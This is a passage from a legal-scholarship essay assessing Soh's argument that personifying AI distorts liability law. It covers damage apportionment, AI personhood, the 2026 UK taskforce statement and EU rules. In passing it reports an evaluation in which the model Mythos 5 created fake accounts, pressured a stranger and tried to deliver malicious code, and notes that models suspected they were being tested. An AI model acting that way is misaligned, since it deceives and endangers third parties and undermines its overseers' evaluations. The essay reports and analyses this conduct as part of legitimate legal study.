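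Those 25 samples also count against Soh's statement that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, since they started from the same summary and ended differently. Language models usually generate text partly at random. Kim's more careful claim, that the output repeats if all the relevant conditions do, still holds, but it doesn't help an operator who can't reproduce them all.

Soh's examples are the most dated part of the article. The recidivism tool cannot propose laws to reduce violent crime, and Sophia, a robot that once said it would destroy humans, can only answer text with text and can't take steps towards destroying anyone. Models in 2026 also produce text, but developers and operators routinely connect them to tools that act on it. However, Soh limited the article to the systems of its time, and connecting a model to the internet is the kind of human decision Soh tells lawyers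 to examine.

Much of the paper's technical account still holds. Developers still obtain weights by running a learning procedure on data, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, although an agent's notes to itself can change what it does next. In the UK AISI case, the testers set the exercise and Mythos 5 chose only how to pursue it, which falls well short of self-government in the legal sense. It would still be a mistake to infer that an agent does only what someone specified.

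AI models can behave very differently in similar situations. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, two newer Anthropic models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (32 per cent against 7 per cent), though Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

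The models behaved very differently in the same set of scenarios. If people differed this much in the same situation, a psychologist would look for the reason in the people. For the models, the obvious place to look is their weights, which Soh counts as part of the situation.

### Weights and upbringing

Soh says that situation dictates what an AI system does, and includes in the situation the weights that result from training, the definition of the task and the inputs the system receives in use. Soh counts the weights as situation because people produced them. Yet Soh also says that a system's "disposition" lies entirely in its formulas, which contain those weights, so the weights count as both situation and disposition.

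Attribution theory does not normally treat the origins of a person's character as part of the situation. In Milgram's experiments, the situation did not include the volunteers' childhoods, although these presumably helped to make some of them obedient and others stubborn. Human character comes from genes, parents and teachers that nobody chooses. If an outside origin makes character situational, then human character is situational too, and the contrast between people and machines disappears.

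Soh answers that human DNA is part of our natural dispositions, whereas people write and "continually" rewrite an AI system. DNA is a convenient comparison for this argument because parents don't normally write it. Upbringing is a harder one, because parents spend years using praise and punishment to try to make a child honest, which is fairly similar to training a model. But developers, unlike parents, can come close to choosing everything the model sees, testing a thousand copies before releasing one, and retraining it years later if it starts to lie.

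This is a real difference, but it concerns how much control someone has, not whether the causes are inside or outside. If a surgeon could open an employee's skull every night and adjust how honest the employee would be the next day, the employee's lies would come from within, but most people would still want to question the surgeon. If an AI system's maker went bankrupt and nobody could alter or switch off the system, its weights would have the same outside origin as before, but nobody would be rewriting them. Soh's answer gives a reason to look closely at the surgeon, but it applies much less to the abandoned system, except in that someone once built and released it.

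The 2026 evidence is stronger for the claim about rewriting than for the claim about writing. After separate security incidents of its own, Anthropic searched its training process for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time, and it suspects that changes in training are the reason. If so, Anthropic changed a tendency that it had never written down and couldn't fully explain. This is more like breeding dogs than writing a rulebook, though breeders still have considerable control over the temperament of the next litter.

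If the premise is about control, it has to allow for degrees. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't change the copies other people have downloaded. An operator may control the tools and the internet connection but not the training, and a user may control only the request. "Fix" is therefore too strong a word for what these people do to a system's behaviour. They shape it and often could have prevented the worst of it, and that is still enough reason for a court to examine what each of them did.

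The link with psychology becomes weaker, though. The fundamental attribution error is a mistake about inner and outer causes, and a judge who found that Mythos 5 was more prone to attack than its successors would not be making that mistake. The judge would be wrong only to infer that nobody else had any control over it. This version should appeal to Soh, who argued for a "control-centric" account of liability for automated vehicles in a 2021 article.

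## Who should answer for the harm: Soh's method, personhood and agency

Soh ends the article with a method for courts. The method takes up about a page and uses letters instead of a concrete example, so an invented case makes it easier to follow.

A developer makes delivery robots that drive along pavements. It warns customers in writing not to send them out in heavy snow, which blurs the cameras. A supermarket sends one out in a snowstorm anyway. The robot takes a shortcut that nobody planned and hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to £100,000. The developer argues that the robot chose the shortcut autonomously.

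1. The court finds out what the robot technically is, setting aside words like "chose". Judges may lack the expertise for this, so Soh would expect whoever claims that a system is autonomous to prove it. Here that is the developer.
2. Whatever the answer, the court lists everyone who shaped the robot's behaviour. The developer comes first, then the supermarket, and perhaps the firm that supplied the maps.
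3. The court divides liability according to how much each of them contributed. Suppose it puts 60 per cent on the supermarket for ignoring the warning and 40 per cent on the developer, which could have made the robot slow down when its cameras blurred. The supermarket owes £60,000 and the developer £40,000.
4. In setting these shares, the court considers each contributor's own circumstances. If the developer's sales staff had told the supermarket that the warning was a formality, the split might become 30 to 70. If nobody in the industry yet knew how to make a robot detect a blurred camera, the developer's share would fall.

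The last step keeps courts from using the method only to find more people to blame. Soh thinks situationism would be "wasted" if courts identified targets with it and then judged each one's character in the usual way.

The court moves on to the second step whatever it finds at the first. A developer that proved its robot autonomous would therefore still be on the list, and the proof could at most reduce its share.

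### Where the percentages come from

"Contribution" is harder to measure than the method suggests. Suppose the robots have the following number of accidents per 10,000 trips.

| Weather | Robot does not slow down | Robot slows down when cameras blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy snow | 5 | 1 |

If the supermarket had waited for clear weather, the risk would have dropped from 5 to 1, so its decision accounts for 80 per cent of the risk. The risk would have dropped by the same amount if the developer had made the robot slow down, so the developer's omission also accounts for 80 per cent. The shares add up to 160 per cent because the extra risk arose only when both mistakes were made.

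So the court needs some other basis for splitting the damages, such as who was more careless or who could have prevented the accident more cheaply. English judges already divide damages between wrongdoers by asking what is just and equitable, which is an imprecise standard. They can use Soh's method to decide whom to consider and what to take into account, but not to calculate each party's share.

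If the supermarket went bankrupt, a strictly proportional rule would leave the pedestrian with only the developer's £40,000. English law generally lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one of the people who wrongfully caused the same injury, and that person can then claim a contribution from the others. Soh doesn't discuss which rule should apply, though the difference to the pedestrian could be £60,000.

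The rule for consequences that a court can't divide is more doubtful. Soh suggests that obligations such as contracts may be best attributed to whoever contributed most to the system's behaviour. In a blog summary, Soh gives an example of a person who buys shares through machine-learning software. If the software's developer did most to determine which shares it bought and at what price, the rule would seem to make the developer the buyer, although the developer never wanted any shares. It would be more natural to bind the person who set the software to trade for them.

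### Control, and doing without fault

The 2023 article relies on Soh's earlier "control-centric" account of automated vehicles for the claim that existing doctrine is adequate. Control is already a familiar idea in negligence. Australian courts, for example, consider it when deciding whether one person owed another a duty of care. Focusing on control also guards against what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes the blame for a complex system they could barely influence. A safety driver who has half a second to take over from a car might well be blamed in this way.

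British legislation has moved in this direction. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to the think tank interface, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives in self-driving mode, and the manufacturer or software developer answers for it instead. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes insurers pay the victims of accidents that a vehicle causes "when driving itself". Soh warns that such wording can make a vehicle look like the responsible party, but cites the 2018 Act in a footnote as a contrary example. The Act deserves more than a footnote, because Parliament used the phrase Soh distrusts and still required insurers to compensate victims.

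Soh admits that examining everyone's contribution may be more complex and expensive than what courts are used to. This could justify going further and adopting no-fault schemes funded by the companies involved, though Soh leaves the details to future work. A fund of this kind would pay the pedestrian £100,000 without anyone having to decide whether to split responsibility 60–40 or 30–70. The scheme would still have to consider contribution when setting its fees, but it could do so using accident statistics for thousands of robots.

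### Making the machine a person

Another proposal is to make the system itself liable for damages. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The resolution mentioned Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. Experts replied in an open letter that the resolution overestimated what robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed its position and considered legal personality unnecessary, because harm involving AI was "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

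Soh points out that AI had not become less sophisticated in those three years, and concludes that the main difference between the resolutions was how they portrayed it. That is a fair description of the texts, but weaker evidence that the portrayal caused the change in policy, since the experts had intervened and voters had elected a new Parliament in 2019. The reversal was also smaller than it looks, because the 2017 resolution, as quoted by Kim, asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the idea as one of several solutions.

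Arguments for personhood come in two kinds, and Soh answers them separately. The first kind depends on the qualities of the machine. The legal scholar Patrick Hubbard, for instance, starts from John Locke's view that humans deserve equal treatment because they have the same faculties, and reasons that a machine with those faculties should have a claim to personhood too. Soh doesn't challenge this principle, but replies that today's systems only appear to have those faculties.

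Other arguments hold that personhood would be useful because it would give victims someone to sue. Mejia (2025), in *Persona Ex Machina*, gives the usual version, arguing that the more autonomous machines are, "the less their actions can be imputed to their owners and users". Soh objects that this argument assumes what it needs to prove, because there is a gap for personhood to fill only if a machine's autonomy stops existing law from reaching the people behind it.

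The reply succeeds against Mejia's version, but someone could argue that legal personhood is useful without mentioning autonomy. A legislator could make each delivery robot a legal person purely for convenience, as with companies, so that it could hold an insurance policy and pay claims from it.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives a better answer to that proposal. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The law could require the car to carry insurance, but it could equally require the manufacturer to carry it, which would make the car's personhood unnecessary. Chesterman concludes that most states could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

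### The argument from coherence

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue for personhood in a way that fits neither of Soh's categories neatly. They care whether the law makes sense as a whole, and distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, and can take away what it gave them. It only recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights come from what they are. A company can't become a non-fictional person.

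Alexander and colleagues think that treating AI systems as objects already strains the law but was still the best option for the systems of 2025, so they agree with Soh about those systems. Their proposal concerns hypothetical future machines with sufficiently human-like abilities. People may want to marry such machines or leave them an inheritance, and the law has no way to let anyone do either with an object. Alexander and colleagues tentatively conclude that recognising some of these machines as non-fictional persons would make the law more coherent.

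The 2023 article doesn't cover machines of that kind, so it can't refute this, but the psychology Soh draws on raises a doubt. If people readily see a character in Pepper the robot after a one-minute speech, their wish to marry a machine is poor evidence that it resembles a spouse. Alexander and colleagues could answer that courts would have to deal with the marriages either way. That may be true, but courts also deal with people who adore their dogs and still treat the dogs as property.

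Recognition would also affect who pays for harm. For humans, this status brings rights such as freedom from slavery and freedom of conscience. If a machine had similar rights, its developer might no longer be free to retrain it or switch it off. A developer with less control would have a better excuse when the machine hurt someone, so this kind of personhood could create the liability gap that the 2017 resolution hoped to close.

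### Agents whose principals pay

Some scholars use the language of agency but still hold people liable. One of Chesterman's options for the future is an "agency status" in limited fields such as trading and logistics. A system with this status could act on behalf of humans but never in its own name, and any liability would trace back to those humans.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin developed the idea in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They note that liability often depends on what someone intended. Existing AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a company that gives a task to a program might escape rules that would have applied to a human employee. They would close this loophole with objective standards. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose liability regardless of fault.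 Ayres and Balkin apply these standards to the program's behaviour, but the people who design, deploy and use it have to meet them and pay for failures.

If a chatbot invented a criminal record for a real person, a court following Soh's approach to search engines would ask whether the company meant to publish what its system was built to produce. That test works for search results but is awkward for the chatbot, because the company built it to give true answers. Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than to a reckless journalist, and ask whether the company took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Their approach works better for the agents of 2026, which sometimes do things that nobody specified or wanted.

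Gervais and Nay reach a similar result in a 2026 white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. According to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), the white paper's main point is that autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. Gervais and Nay treat intent functionally, as a matter of how a system operates rather than what it experiences. A court taking this approach could call the fake accounts that Mythos 5 created in the UK AISI exercise a deception without deciding whether the model has a mind. It could then ask which people should have prevented the deception.

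Soh would probably worry that judges who regularly hear "agent" and "intent" will forget the qualification. The words do carry a legal risk, at least in England, where a claimant who took "agent" literally and sued an AI system's owner on that basis would lose. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong because the employee is a person who committed one. An AI system isn't a person, so its owner can't be liable in this way for what it does.

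### The UK statement of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement of about 130 pages on who is liable under English private law when AI causes harm that nobody intended. The statement is a good test of Soh's position. It doesn't bind courts, but they are likely to consult it because few such cases have reached them.

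Soh predicted that existing doctrines would have fewer problems with AI once lawyers stopped thinking of it as an autonomous being, and wrote that the law needed to change "how the law conceptualises AI systems". The taskforce partly confirmed this. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it concluded that contract, negligence and other established rules can generally deal with AI and that England needs no wholly new regime.

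But the taskforce reached that conclusion while still defining AI as "technology that is autonomous". It even treats autonomy as a reason to hold developers liable, and considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would answer for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* describes this as a sliding scale, on which a developer's risk of liability grows as its system needs less human input. Mejia claims the opposite from the same description of the technology.

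So calling AI autonomous doesn't have to lead lawyers to an accountability gap. The outcome seems to depend on whether they go on to ask who built and deployed the system. In Soh's defence, the taskforce did ask this, despite its definition. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, made Soh's point when he told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". According to LawtechUK's list, the experts the taskforce consulted even included Ryan Abbott, who led the campaign to name DABUS as an inventor.

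The taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has actively sent out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls this somewhat surprising because it seems to punish developers for being careful, although a developer that left known faults alone would run legal risks of its own. The taskforce's view fits Soh's account particularly well. Soh stresses that people continually rewrite these systems, so on that account an update is a sign of control, and control is a good reason for a duty.

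The exception for unforeseeable acts could become broad. Soh calls it "eminently foreseeable" that mistakes in building or deploying AI could cause harm, which is true but very general. A court will want to know whether the developer could foresee this kind of act. Before July 2026, few people might have expected an AI agent to use fake accounts to pressure a stranger. Now that the incident is public, a developer would find it much harder to claim that such an act was unforeseeable.

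### The gaps that remain

The taskforce concedes that some victims may go without compensation, because a negligence claim fails if everybody took reasonable care. Strict liability, which requires no fault, could then help the pedestrian in the snow, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective physical products, including robots. It generally wouldn't help someone who followed dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, since the Act doesn't apply to software alone. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

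The other difficulty is proof. A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's mistake. With an opaque system, it may be impossible to reconstruct what would have happened without the mistake. A&O Shearman list several ways courts could respond. Judges can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and experts can rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos under more than one employer and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have not extended this approach beyond personal injury.

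Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes two further routes to liability that the taskforce added after its public consultation. Where several people's breaches combined to cause a single harm, it may be enough that each made a material contribution. Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, can't be passed on, so a hospital may have to pay for harm caused by a faulty AI tool even if it chose the tool carefully.

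The Law Gazette paraphrases Lavy as saying that the gap in proving causation is "more theoretical than real". The taskforce is less confident about highly autonomous agents and accepts that courts may struggle to hold their providers liable unless tort law develops.

These gaps come from the opacity of AI systems and the limits of fault-based liability, not from mistaking machines for people, so they would remain even if every judge in England accepted Soh's argument. The four steps would require companies to prove their claims of autonomy, but they wouldn't otherwise make a victim's case easier to prove. The no-fault schemes that Soh mentions in passing would help victims more than a better description of AI would.

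### California and the European Union

California has enacted something close to Soh's first step. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This is stricter than Soh's proposal, which would let a company try to prove autonomy. But the company may still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. Lawyers will presumably recast many of their arguments about autonomy as arguments about foreseeability.

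Soh welcomed the European Union's draft AI Act as a sign that lawmakers were looking at the people around AI systems, but agreed with the scholar Lilian Edwards that it put too much of the responsibility on the initial provider. The Act, which became law in 2024, regulates safety but doesn't itself provide for compensating victims. Two other proposals from 2022 addressed compensation, and Kim explains that both were mainly meant to make it easier for victims to prove their case.

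In 2025 the Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive was adopted, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone injured by faulty software in the EU may therefore have a claim without proving fault where someone in England would not. The Commission justified both directives partly by the "autonomy" of AI, a description that Kim and Soh reject, but the Product Liability Directive still helps victims.

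### Reception

Other scholars seem to have made little use of the article so far. No extended discussion or confirmed citation of it has been found. English lawyers have long preferred to extend old rules to new technology, so the resemblance between Soh's conclusions and the taskforce's is not a sign of influence.

Soh was also not the first to warn against personifying machines. Neil Richards and William Smart called the mistake the "android fallacy" in 2016, and both Soh and Chesterman borrow the term. Soh's article added a new psychological explanation of the mistake, which nobody appears to have taken up.
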